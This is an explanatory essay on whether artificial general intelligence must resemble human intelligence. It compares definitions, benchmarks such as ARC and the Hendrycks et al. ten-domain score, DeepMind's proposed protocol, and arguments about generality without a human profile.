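# Must Artificial General Intelligence Resemble Human Intelligence?

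## What "general", "human-level" and "human-similar" mean

Researchers generally agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an artificial system that can learn and act effectively in a wide range of domains, including domains its makers did not build into it. They disagree about what else the term implies. Many researchers and companies add that the system must perform at least as well as people, and some expect it to have roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as people. Others reject both ideas, and a few doubt that "general intelligence" refers to a single thing. The dispute matters in practice because most tests of progress toward AGI compare systems with people. If a general system need not resemble people, a test built around human abilities can badly overrate or underrate it.

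### General and narrow

People usually explain general intelligence by comparing humans with chimpanzees. The two are close relatives, and a human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yet humans do algebra, drive cars and build skyscrapers, none of which evolution prepared them for. Arbital's *Artificial General Intelligence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, adds a comparison with bees and beavers. Bees make hives and beavers make dams, but a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure. General intelligence is whatever lets humans do this, the capacity to learn and act effectively in many domains that neither a designer nor evolution built in.

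This capacity comes in degrees. People learn to walk far more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is objectively the simpler problem. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel grants that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, but holds that some systems can be more general than others. General intelligence also differs from IQ. Psychologists find that people's scores on different tests correlate, and they infer a common factor that accounts for much of the variation. That factor describes differences among people, whereas the comparison with chimpanzees concerns something nearly all people share.

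The standard contrast with general intelligence is a chess program. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have learned to play draughts or drive a car. Researchers call such systems narrow. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* describes them as showing intelligence only within their specific domains. Performance and generality are therefore separate quantities, and a machine can have superhuman performance with almost no generality.

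### How the two ideas grew together

Mark Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on future weapons, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". This definition sets a human standard of performance but requires no other likeness to humans. Gubrud wrote that designers might or might not model such systems on the brain, and that the systems did not need consciousness or any other competence irrelevant to their use. He expected real systems to be "only roughly anthropomorphic" and to bypass human equivalence.

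The term in use today has a separate origin. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI with broad capabilities, provisionally titled "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He asked friends for a better title, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, gives 2001. The editors decided against "strong AI", partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed wrong for a chess program as strong as Deep Blue.

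The book's definition, which Burnell and colleagues quote, requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was created. It does not mention humans. Yet *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that proposed "Levels of AGI", credits Legg and Goertzel with the different idea of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Humans are the only clear example of general intelligence, so it is easy to move from requiring a machine to be as general as humans to requiring it to be as capable as humans. OpenAI's charter goes further and defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, without mentioning learning.

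*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, uses "human-level" in its title but argues in its text that current language models have "general" intelligence. It defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and it calls the view that intelligence requires a body an anthropocentric bias. Daniel Story, commenting under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, found this puzzling because the definition itself takes humans as its measure. Chen and colleagues could answer that moving a body is not a cognitive task. But then somebody has to decide which human abilities count, because the word "general" doesn't specify them.

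### Level, profile and method

"Human-similar" is looser still, because a machine can resemble people in overall level, in competency profile or in inner method.

*Level* is how well a system performs overall. "Human-level" means performing about as well as a stated group of people on a stated set of tasks, and whether a system qualifies can depend on the choice of group or tasks. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its written English against that of literate, fluent adults. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A program that beats half of that sample at chess might lose to nearly everyone at a chess club. The human baseline is the chosen group's scores on the same tasks under the same conditions.

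Some critics think the problem with "human-level" is more than a missing definition. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that there is no canonical set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities, and no fixed budget of resources for the comparison. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) concludes that human-level intelligence is "neither a neutral target nor a single threshold". Both objections count against "human-level" used on its own, but much less against a claim that specifies which tasks and which people it refers to.

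A system's *competency profile* is its pattern of strengths and weaknesses across domains, usually measured against human scores. Researchers usually call a profile "jagged" if it is far above human performance in some domains and far below it in others.

*Method* is how the system gets its results. Morris and colleagues leave method out of their definition of AGI because they hold that a definition should concern capabilities, not processes, and Burnell and colleagues do the same. Under either framework, a machine could qualify as AGI without thinking like a human.

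Two systems can work by similar methods and still differ in their level and profile of ability. A chimpanzee's brain works by much the same biological means as a human one but can do far less. Gubrud pointed out that a machine that copied human thinking exactly would never tire, would have direct access to calculating hardware and databases, and could be copied without twenty years of education. He concluded that reproducing human intelligence probably means surpassing human capability.

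Similar results also don't guarantee a similar method. In the same Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin gave the extreme case, a look-up table large enough to hold a good reply to anything a person might type. It would give passable answers without understanding anything. No one could build such a table, but Maudlin's point is conceptual. *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's reply to the *Nature* comment, describes a more practical case, an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people but used different criteria. When the evidence was mixed or thin, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently.

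Quattrociocchi and colleagues interpret this as a difference in process hidden beneath matching outputs. But the difference was only partly hidden, because confidence is also an output, and a more detailed test would have shown a difference in profile. So method may matter even to someone who cares only about performance, because two systems that agree on easy cases can differ on hard ones.

### Two invented systems

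An example with invented scores illustrates the difference between level and profile. The human reference scores 100 in each of four domains.

| | Mathematics | Writing | Spatial reasoning | Social judgement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| System A | 250 | 100 | 40 | 10 | 100 |
| System B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

System A is human-level on average, but its profile of abilities is quite unlike a human's. It is superb at mathematics and has almost no idea what its colleagues want, a weakness that an employer who relied on the average would miss. System B is broad and has the same relative strengths and weaknesses as a human, but it performs at three-fifths of human level in every area. Neither system needs a brain-like method.

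Which of them is more general? It depends on the rule.

| Rule for "more general" | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 100 | 60 | A |
| Geometric mean (fourth root of the product) | 56 | 60 | B |
| Lowest score | 10 | 60 | B |
| Number of domains at 100 or above | 2 | 0 | A |
| Number of domains at 50 or above | 2 | 4 | B |
| Score reached in most domains (three of four) | 40 | 60 | B |

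The average is a poor measure of breadth, because a calculator-like machine that scores 400 in mathematics and zero in everything else also averages 100. The average also depends on the unit. If A were the unit, scoring 100 in every domain by definition, the human reference would score 40, 100, 250 and 1,000. That is a very jagged profile, and its average of about 348 is more than three times A's, although the two tie when the human is the unit. People have an even profile in the first table because they are its unit of measurement. Changing the unit does not affect rankings by geometric mean, which put B slightly ahead.

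Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. Everything then hangs on the target. Set it at 100 and A leads by two domains to none; set it at 50 and B leads by four to two. Their ratings also require a minimum performance across most tasks, which corresponds to the last row of the table and favours B. (They use percentiles of skilled adults where this example uses raw scores, but the logic carries over.)

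Even that result depends on how the domains are divided. If we split mathematics into algebra, geometry and probability, and A scores 250 in all three, A reaches 100 in four of the six domains and its average rises to 150. By the "most domains" rule, A now rates 100 against B's 60, though neither machine has changed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) calls this the decisive weakness of definitions based on outperforming people, because performance is only as general as the set of tasks, and whoever makes the claim picks the set.

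The lowest score seems a safer rule because splitting a strong domain cannot raise it, but it works only if the list is limited to domains that people can handle. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) mention echolocation in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Some animals do it well and humans do not, so people would have a very low minimum too if the list included it.

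All six rules also leave out learning. Suppose programmers wrote B as four separate modules and it can never acquire a fifth skill, while A taught itself spatial reasoning from scratch and is still improving. A then has the better claim to generality under the definition at the start of this section, whatever the table shows. If their histories were swapped, B would have the better claim. Scores on known tasks are fairly weak evidence about general intelligence until someone adds a task the designers did not foresee.

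Researchers take three broad positions on this. The first, represented by Burnell and colleagues, is that a general system should match people across the whole range of human abilities. The second is that a system can be general without having a human level or profile of ability. Goertzel, as Chace reports in *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, regards the human level as arbitrary, though a useful yardstick for economists and sociologists. The third is that no single scale of general intelligence exists. In Goldfeder and colleagues' version, humans are specialists too, and researchers should measure how quickly a system learns new tasks and how wide a range of them it can learn.

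## The case for human intelligence as the target

In 1950, saying that a thinking machine should resemble people meant that it should be able to pass for a person in conversation. Most defenders of a human target now want a machine that learns as efficiently as people do, or one that matches them in every major mental ability. They had good reasons to give up on imitation, but some of those reasons also weaken the case for the newer targets.

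### The Turing test

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed his test in a 1950 article. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and tries to work out which is which. The machine passes if the interrogator can't tell. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad explains the appeal in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*. If you could talk to both candidates about anything, for as long as you liked, and never suspected that one was a computer, it would be arbitrary to deny that the computer was intelligent merely because someone told you what it was.

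In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, the psychologist Robert French (1990) agreed that any machine that passed the test would have to be intelligent. But he argued that the test was almost useless, because only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass it. Intelligent machines without that experience would fail along with stupid ones.

He made the point with a parable about a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals anyone knows. Two philosophers there fail to define flight, so they agree to certify a machine as flying only if they can never tell it apart from a seagull on radar. Bullets and soap bubbles fail this test, as they should, but so do helicopters, jet aircraft, bats and hummingbirds. The philosophers have a test for flying like a Nordic seagull, so anything that passes can fly, but something that fails may be able to fly too.

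To show that an intelligent machine would fail the test, French described how an interrogator could catch it. People recognise the word "butter" faster if they have just seen "bread". The day before the test, the interrogator times a group of people on many such pairs. She then gives both candidates the same task and judges the one whose times are closer to the group's average to be the human. If somebody objects that reaction times have nothing to do with intelligence, she can instead ask the candidates to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear. French expected most people to dislike the first and like the second, because "Flugly" faintly recalls "snugly", "cuddly" and the Ugly Duckling. He called such questions subcognitive because they expose associations below the level of conscious thought. He held that nobody could separate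 them from ordinary questions, and that any conversation broad enough to test intelligence would contain some.

Even a difference in body shape would be detectable. French imagined a being exactly like us except that its eyes were on its knees. It would experience bicycles, long trousers and crowded hallways differently, and its associations would reveal the difference, although no one thinks the position of the eyes is essential to intelligence. Ten years later, French (2000) defended the same conclusion in *Peeking behind the screen*, including the claim that typed questions can reveal physical differences between the candidates.

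French's parable has held up better than his prediction. He assumed that a machine could acquire human associations only by living among the things they concern, since no programmer could enter them all by hand. But language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, which carries many of those associations, so a model with no experience of teddy bears may still rate "Flugly" much as people do. That would show the interrogator that the model had absorbed a human culture, but not whether it could master an unfamiliar subject. Testing for imitation also penalises strengths. The invented System A in the earlier table would reveal itself as a machine through its superb mathematics as well as its inability to read its colleagues, though only the inability is a defect.

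French also complained that the test is all or nothing. Spiders have a little intelligence, sparrows more, and dogs and monkeys more still, and a good test should roughly reflect these differences. He suggested that researchers would have to study general intelligence through capacities such as forming categories, making analogies, learning new concepts and adapting old ones to new surroundings.

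### Learning efficiency over a human range of tasks

The AI researcher François Chollet set out this argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He begins by questioning skill as a measure of intelligence. A chess program's strength may mainly reflect the people who built it, because developers can put knowledge into a system directly or train it on an enormous number of examples. ARC Prize, the organisation behind a series of benchmarks based on Chollet's paper, describes this as "buying" skill and holds that it hides how well the system itself can generalise.

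Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. What matters is how much a system gets out of its prior knowledge and its experience when it faces a task that neither prepared it for. He states the definition in terms of algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that can produce it. Without the refinements, each task contributes roughly

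generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

to a system's intelligence. Generalisation difficulty is higher the less the system's experience resembles what it must finally do. The full measure averages these contributions over a set of tasks, with weights for how much we value skill at each.

Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a new board game with a generalisation difficulty of 12. The first started with 2 units of relevant knowledge and needed 4 units of practice, so it scores 12 ÷ (2 + 4) = 2. The second started with 20 units and needed 40, so it scores 12 ÷ (20 + 40) = 0.2. An ordinary leaderboard would show a tie, but on Chollet's measure the first system is ten times as intelligent, at least at this game.

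The measure is undefined until someone specifies which tasks to average over, and the choice matters because no learner is efficient at every conceivable task. A learner that expects objects to persist and to move along continuous paths will pick up most games quickly, but the same expectations would slow it down in a world where objects vanished at random. Chollet chooses the range of tasks that humans can handle, because that is the range we know how to specify and care about.

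Starting knowledge needs the same treatment, because a comparison of learning speeds is meaningless if one candidate already knows the answers. Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few before-and-after examples, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. Chollet designed the puzzles around an explicit list of assumptions, such as that the world contains objects and that they can be counted, which he kept as close as possible to the assumptions people are born with. He claims that ARC can therefore measure a human-like form of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems without relying on stored knowledge.

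ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. The comparison covers only learning efficiency, measured on human tasks with roughly human starting assumptions. The system can use any method, and it doesn't need to know what an educated person knows.

Chollet's argument is probably the best reason for a human target. Any measure of learning needs a scope, and a critic who rejects the human one has to propose another. The argument doesn't depend on humans happening to be the only example available. But it also makes the target a choice. Someone who cared mainly about designing proteins could choose a different scope, follow the rest of Chollet's reasoning, and rank the same machines differently.

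The latest benchmark in the series simplifies the idea so that people and machines can take the same test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test in which a player enters an unfamiliar environment and is scored on how many actions it takes to solve it. A system beats the benchmark when it matches or exceeds human action efficiency, averaged over all the private environments. The action count is a proxy for several resources, including data, time, computing power and risk. Taking fewer actions means less exploration and less exposure to hazards. But a system that computes for an hour between moves can score as well as one that moves immediately, even though the extra computing costs money.

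*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a sympathetic dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a more practical worry, that the benchmarks may measure aptitude at one class of abstract puzzle. It also notes that Chollet's definition doesn't settle whether AGI must set goals of its own or only solve tasks on request. The worry about puzzles counts against ARC more than against the definition, which doesn't mention them. Still, ARC's makers had to release a second version after systems beat the first by using large amounts of computing power, which is much like the way of gaining skill that Chollet wanted to rule out.

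### A definition from human intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and lists abilities. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its thirty-odd authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus and the psychologist Kevin McGrew.

They wanted a cognitive definition because they thought the economic alternatives measured the wrong thing. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit, but the iPhone has made enormous profits without being intelligent. In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, Marcus extends the objection to definitions based on the share of jobs that machines take over, which he thinks mix facts about capital and wages with facts about minds.

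Hendrycks and colleagues based their list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory builds on correlations between people's test scores. Someone who is good at mentally rotating shapes, for example, is often also good at mentally folding paper. A statistical method called factor analysis groups tests whose scores correlate. More than a century of this work has produced a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom. Nearly all the major clinical intelligence tests given to one person at a time now follow the theory, openly or implicitly.

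The definition adapts ten broad abilities and weights each at 10%, with a total score of 100% meaning AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI language models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain (10 points each) | What the tasks cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
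| Mathematics | arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction, induction, planning, inferring what others believe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | retaining new facts, events and instructions | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling ideas fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
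| Visual processing | perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | reading, reacting and comparing quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (%)** | | **27** | **57** |

(An earlier version of the paper put GPT-5 at 58%, the figure quoted in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which proposes a different way of combining the ten scores.)

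GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. Of the 43 points it is missing, 22 are in the three memory domains. It scored zero for long-term memory storage, which covers requests any colleague could handle, such as recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation or formatting a balance sheet to the new standard the team discussed this week. Neither model retained such information after a session ended.

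Some of the other losses are harder to interpret. In retrieval, GPT-5 scores 4 out of 6 for fluency but 0 out of 4 for accuracy, because it often hallucinates, stating falsehoods as if it remembered them. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), which shares a co-author, Adam Khoja, with the definition, reports that GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of very specific facts, when it had no internet access. It also reports that the Claude models, from the rival company Anthropic, did much better and came close to human rates. The zero therefore describes one company's model and is weaker evidence about language models in general.

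GPT-5 also loses 3 points in reasoning, and Khoja and Hiscott suspect that poor visual perception is the cause. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual-pattern IQ test, the top models score 15 to 40 points higher when they get a verbal description of the pictures. Models also do much worse on ARC puzzles when the grids are enlarged without changing the logic, a change that people would hardly notice. If they are right, one weakness in perception lowers a model's scores in both vision and reasoning, so the ten scores are not independent of each other.

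The scoring suits a human target very well because it caps each domain at 10, so a model that is far better than any educated adult at mathematics gets no more credit than one that is just good enough. This prevents the calculator-like machine of the earlier example from qualifying as AGI because one very high score raises its average. The cap still allows other odd results. If the invented systems' scores are capped in the same way, A's mathematics score falls from 250 to 100 and its average to 62.5, against 60 for B. The two would look almost equally close to AGI, although A is useless at social judgement and B is mediocre at everything.

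"Well-educated adult" is also a higher standard than it sounds. The mathematics tasks include an improper integral, and one auditory task is to judge which note in a tune is out of place. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered all the tested areas, and that a college degree is not enough. Many graduates would fall short, so a machine could be as general as most people we know and still not count as AGI.

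No official score for a 2026 model seems to exist. In August 2026 the project's website, maintained by Hendrycks and colleagues, still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% score is for a model from August 2025, so it is a poor guide to systems released since. In October 2025, Khoja personally forecast a 50% chance that some company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close every gap except long-term memory storage, which they thought would need a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. In *Do we already have AGI?*, a commentary written after the definition came out, Todd still lists learning from experience over more than about a week among the things frontier models do worse than people.

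### Contortions and the engine

A user may never notice a model's zero for memory, because the model's strengths can compensate for its weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and discuss two. The first relies on the context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once. A programmer can load a large body of code into the window for every session. This is expensive and can overload the model's attention, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to fail on work that builds on days or weeks of experience. The second is search, which lets a model look up facts it would otherwise recall incorrectly. This fixes many errors but doesn't give the model a growing store of its own experience.

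A manager might tell an office assistant of this kind on Monday that a client hates phone calls. If somebody adds this to a file that the software loads every morning, the assistant will behave on Friday as though it remembered. After a year with forty clients and hundreds of small corrections, the file may be too long for the model to use well, and it will lack everything that nobody thought to write down. A human assistant would have picked up much of that without trying.

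But people use notebooks too, and a workaround that never failed would be hard to distinguish from the ability it replaced. This makes Hendrycks and colleagues' position awkward. They say that their definition concerns capabilities, and a well-kept file could pass some of their memory tasks, including the grocery list. Yet they also want to know whether a system has the underlying narrow abilities that humans have, so that compensating strategies don't count, which makes method matter as well as performance. The charge of contortion is convincing if the workaround fails on some task that matters, but otherwise the charge is only that the machine succeeds in an unfamiliar way.

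Hendrycks and colleagues explain why each ability matters by comparing intelligence to an engine. Overall intelligence is the horsepower, the ten abilities are the parts, and the weakest part limits the output however good the others are. Khoja and Hiscott similarly suggest that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that adding up ten scores fits badly with this view. A system could score 90% with zero for memory storage, and the total would hide the kind of amnesia that results. They advise publishing the whole profile with the total.

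The analogy also assumes that every good engine has the same parts, but which parts an engine needs depends on its design. A petrol engine won't run without spark plugs, while a diesel engine doesn't need them because it ignites its fuel by compression. We can learn from human psychology which parts human intelligence needs, but we can find out whether a machine needs them only by watching what the machine fails to do.

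### DeepMind's protocol

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind come closer to testing that. They name ten faculties, drawing on brain imaging, studies of patients and computational models as well as on tests. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which covers producing text, speech and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
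- executive functions such as planning and holding back a tempting response

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

This list overlaps with that of Hendrycks and colleagues but divides the mind differently. Hendrycks and colleagues split memory into working memory, storage and retrieval, which together make up 30% of their total score. Burnell and colleagues do not separate short-term from long-term memory mechanisms, arguing that these mechanisms belong to the human brain and may not be relevant to AI. They also exclude speed from the faculties and would measure it separately, because it depends partly on hardware and networks. If we average GPT-5's three published memory scores into one domain and weight the resulting eight domains equally, its total rises from 57% to about 65%. Removing speed as well raises it to about 70%. Both teams start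 from the science of human cognition, but that science does not settle how to divide a machine's abilities.

The protocol has three stages. First, evaluators give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate particular abilities and vary in format and in difficulty for people. Evaluators should keep them private so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and independent auditors should check both the tasks and the results. Second, the large, representative sample of adults with an upper secondary education described earlier does the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. This sample sets a lower bar than the well-educated adult of the 2025 definition. Third, the evaluators calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms in each faculty.

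The result is a profile of ten percentiles, and Burnell and colleagues discuss three possible patterns. A system below the median on at least one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten should do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample on every faculty, but Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

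The middle pattern is more demanding than it looks, because few people are above the median in everything. If the ten faculties varied independently, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to rise together, so the real share is higher. It would be one in eleven if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve. A machine with this profile would be at the human median in each faculty, but most people would fall below it in at least one, so the profile describes the abilities of a human population better than those of a typical person.

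So far, Burnell and colleagues have only proposed their protocol. The profiles they present are of hypothetical systems, and they report large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They argue that earlier efforts, including those of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues, cover too little of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Their protocol would supply those comparisons if carried out.

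The plan rests on Burnell and colleagues' hypothesis that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. A system that can't plan would struggle with long tasks of many steps, and one with poor social understanding would do badly at tasks that involve dealing with several people at once. The claim is modest and could turn out to be false. A system might score poorly on attention, for example, and still do every task that people need done. Burnell and colleagues think there are good theoretical reasons for the hypothesis but acknowledge that the empirical work remains to be done.

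They also say that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence. This follows from treating human generality as having all ten faculties, so it needs no experiment. If a test showed that a system lagged in attention but could do every ordinary job, one could still say that it lacked human generality, but the lack would no longer matter.

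### Does the only example set the standard?

One objection to all these proposals is that they base a standard on a single example. Humans show that a certain combination of abilities is enough for general intelligence, but not that each ability is necessary, just as a seagull doesn't show that flight requires feathers. The objection applies least to Chollet, who uses humans to choose the tasks and their starting assumptions but doesn't require a list of human faculties. It applies most to the ten-domain definition, under which a system that lacks any domain scores below 100% whatever else it can do.

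Human evidence can also mislead by leaving out essential abilities. Factor analysis finds the dimensions along which people differ, so an ability that every healthy adult has to the same degree produces no factor, however essential it is. A machine could lack such an ability, and a checklist drawn only from human test batteries would not include it. Hendrycks and colleagues partly guard against this by asking questions that hardly any adult would get wrong, such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, but someone has to think of those questions, and people are bad at noticing what they all take for granted.

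Burnell and colleagues concede that some aspects of human cognition will probably prove irrelevant to artificial systems, and that such systems will probably have processes people lack. They note that some machines already perceive the world through lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They call their taxonomy a starting point. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their list is not exhaustive and omits bodily skill, that its examples are in English and culturally specific, and that other weightings would be reasonable. Marcus, who signed their paper without agreeing with every detail, calls several of its decisions fairly arbitrary and warns that developers can game any benchmark. He hopes the paper won't become a static checklist.

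Defenders can grant all this and still have a strong reply. Many people want AGI to do what people do, so people are the right comparison, whatever intelligence may be in the abstract. Human work has developed around human abilities. A manager explains a preference once because employees remember it, and a meeting goes quickly because those present can guess what the others already know. Such tasks require memory and social understanding whether a person or a machine does them, and a list of human abilities is a reasonable first guess at what else they require. On this view, Burnell and colleagues need to show only that ordinary tasks draw on the ten faculties, which experiments can test, and not that every possible mind has them.

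The reply supports comparing such systems with people on tasks that people do. It supports testing separate abilities only to the extent that weak scores predict failures on those tasks, and it gives no reason to mark a system down for storing its memories in a file if the file works. It also doesn't cover every system that people might want to build or have reason to fear. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "Pandemic AI", which could engineer a new and dangerous pathogen, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could run sophisticated attacks on power grids or financial systems. Either could arrive while the AGI score was still well below 100%.

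## The case that generality can come without a human profile

Human abilities may be a poor guide to what a general learner needs, even if they are a good guide to human jobs. Arbital's definition of AGI, in a version that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky edited in February 2017, uses only the comparison with chimpanzees and sets no standard of human performance. It leaves open how much of human ability a general learner needs and how much is primate inheritance. There is an evolutionary argument that the inherited part may be large.

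### What evolution added and what it kept

Evolution produced people by altering earlier primates a little at a time, and whatever made our ancestors general learners was added to the abilities they already had. Nearly every healthy adult can therefore walk, run, throw a stone and outwit a rival, as well as learn algebra, and nobody has seen general learning without those other abilities.

Nobody can rerun human evolution without stone-throwing to find out whether it mattered to our intelligence. For all anyone knows, a general machine could lack some abilities that people take for granted. It could be weaker than a human overall if its designers left out much of the specialised equipment that evolution gave us. It could also have abilities that no human has. Human brains evolved for problems quite unlike programming, which is one reason people write so many bugs. A machine with circuits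 specialised for code, as parts of our brains are for vision, might write a correct program as easily as we recognise a face.

A machine could have gaps like these, even in things people find easy, and still be general, because people have gaps too. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from the online supplement to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that humans can't learn to play chess as well as the best programs, at least within the time limits of a game. Yet a human's ability to learn to solve new problems is immensely more general than Deep Blue's.

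The argument shows only that such a machine is possible, not how likely anyone is to build one or which human abilities it could lack. The gaps also need not be permanent. A general learner that starts with no feel for other people can study them, much as we study calculus. Designers also can't count on leaving an ability out, because some abilities may rely on so many of the same underlying processes that a system with one will have the other, as with driving a blue car and driving a red one.

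### Weaker than a person and still general

A machine that wasn't built for any particular trade might learn some Portuguese, basic bookkeeping and how to repair a boiler in a year, each about as well as a slow apprentice. It might also combine these skills, using the accounts to work out that one boiler costs more to repair than to replace, but never learn to read facial expressions. No employer would choose this machine over a competent adult, and it would fail any test that required human-level performance. But it would have what chimpanzees lack, and it would be an AGI by the definition at the start of this section.

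Young children have general intelligence that falls short of the adult level. A two-year-old can't do any of those jobs, yet she is learning a language, the layout of a house and the habits of a cat, and nobody would call her intelligence narrow. Children show that generality doesn't require adult performance, but they don't show that it can come without a human profile, because they are developing one. The imagined machine would have a new and stable kind of mind, unlike that of a child or a disabled adult.

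Someone who watches only for human-level scores would ignore the apprentice machine until it reached them. But if the machine was weak mainly because it lacked computing power, its owners might make it an expert by buying more hardware, without a new idea. Whether that would work depends on why the machine was weak, which the argument from evolution does not explain.

### Goertzel's definition and Yampolskiy's proof

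The argument from evolution fits Goertzel's view of AGI, which isn't tied to the human level. But the definition in his book with Pennachin still requires some self-understanding and self-control, which we know mainly from ourselves. A machine that handled unfamiliar problems well but knew almost nothing about itself would not meet this definition. Goertzel and Pennachin may be right to require self-understanding, but the argument gives a reason to ask whether every general mind needs it or humans merely happen to have it.

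The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks he can prove that AGI and human-level AI are different things. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) begins with an imaginary company that announces a human-level AI and invites you to try it. You ask it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise your phone number. The AI fails at both, and its makers explain that most people would fail too.

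In his proof, Yampolskiy defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. He then lists tasks that he believes no unaided human could learn efficiently, such as extracting a password from the sound of typing, or telling from an image of the retina whether a person smokes. Narrow AI systems already do these things, so by his definition humans aren't general, and neither is an AI limited to human abilities.

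The conclusion follows from the premises, but it depends almost entirely on the definition. If general intelligence means learning in a *wide* range of domains, as it has so far, someone who can't read retinas can still have it. Yampolskiy's definition is also strange. Under it, a machine that can learn everything except how to read retinas isn't general, just like a machine that can learn only to read retinas.

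The premise about human limits is also less secure than it looks. To show that humans can't learn a task, Yampolskiy suggests estimating how fast an average person processes information and showing that even 120 years would be too short. That would make the task impossible in practice, but only because of human speed and lifespan. A person who lived long enough might still learn it.

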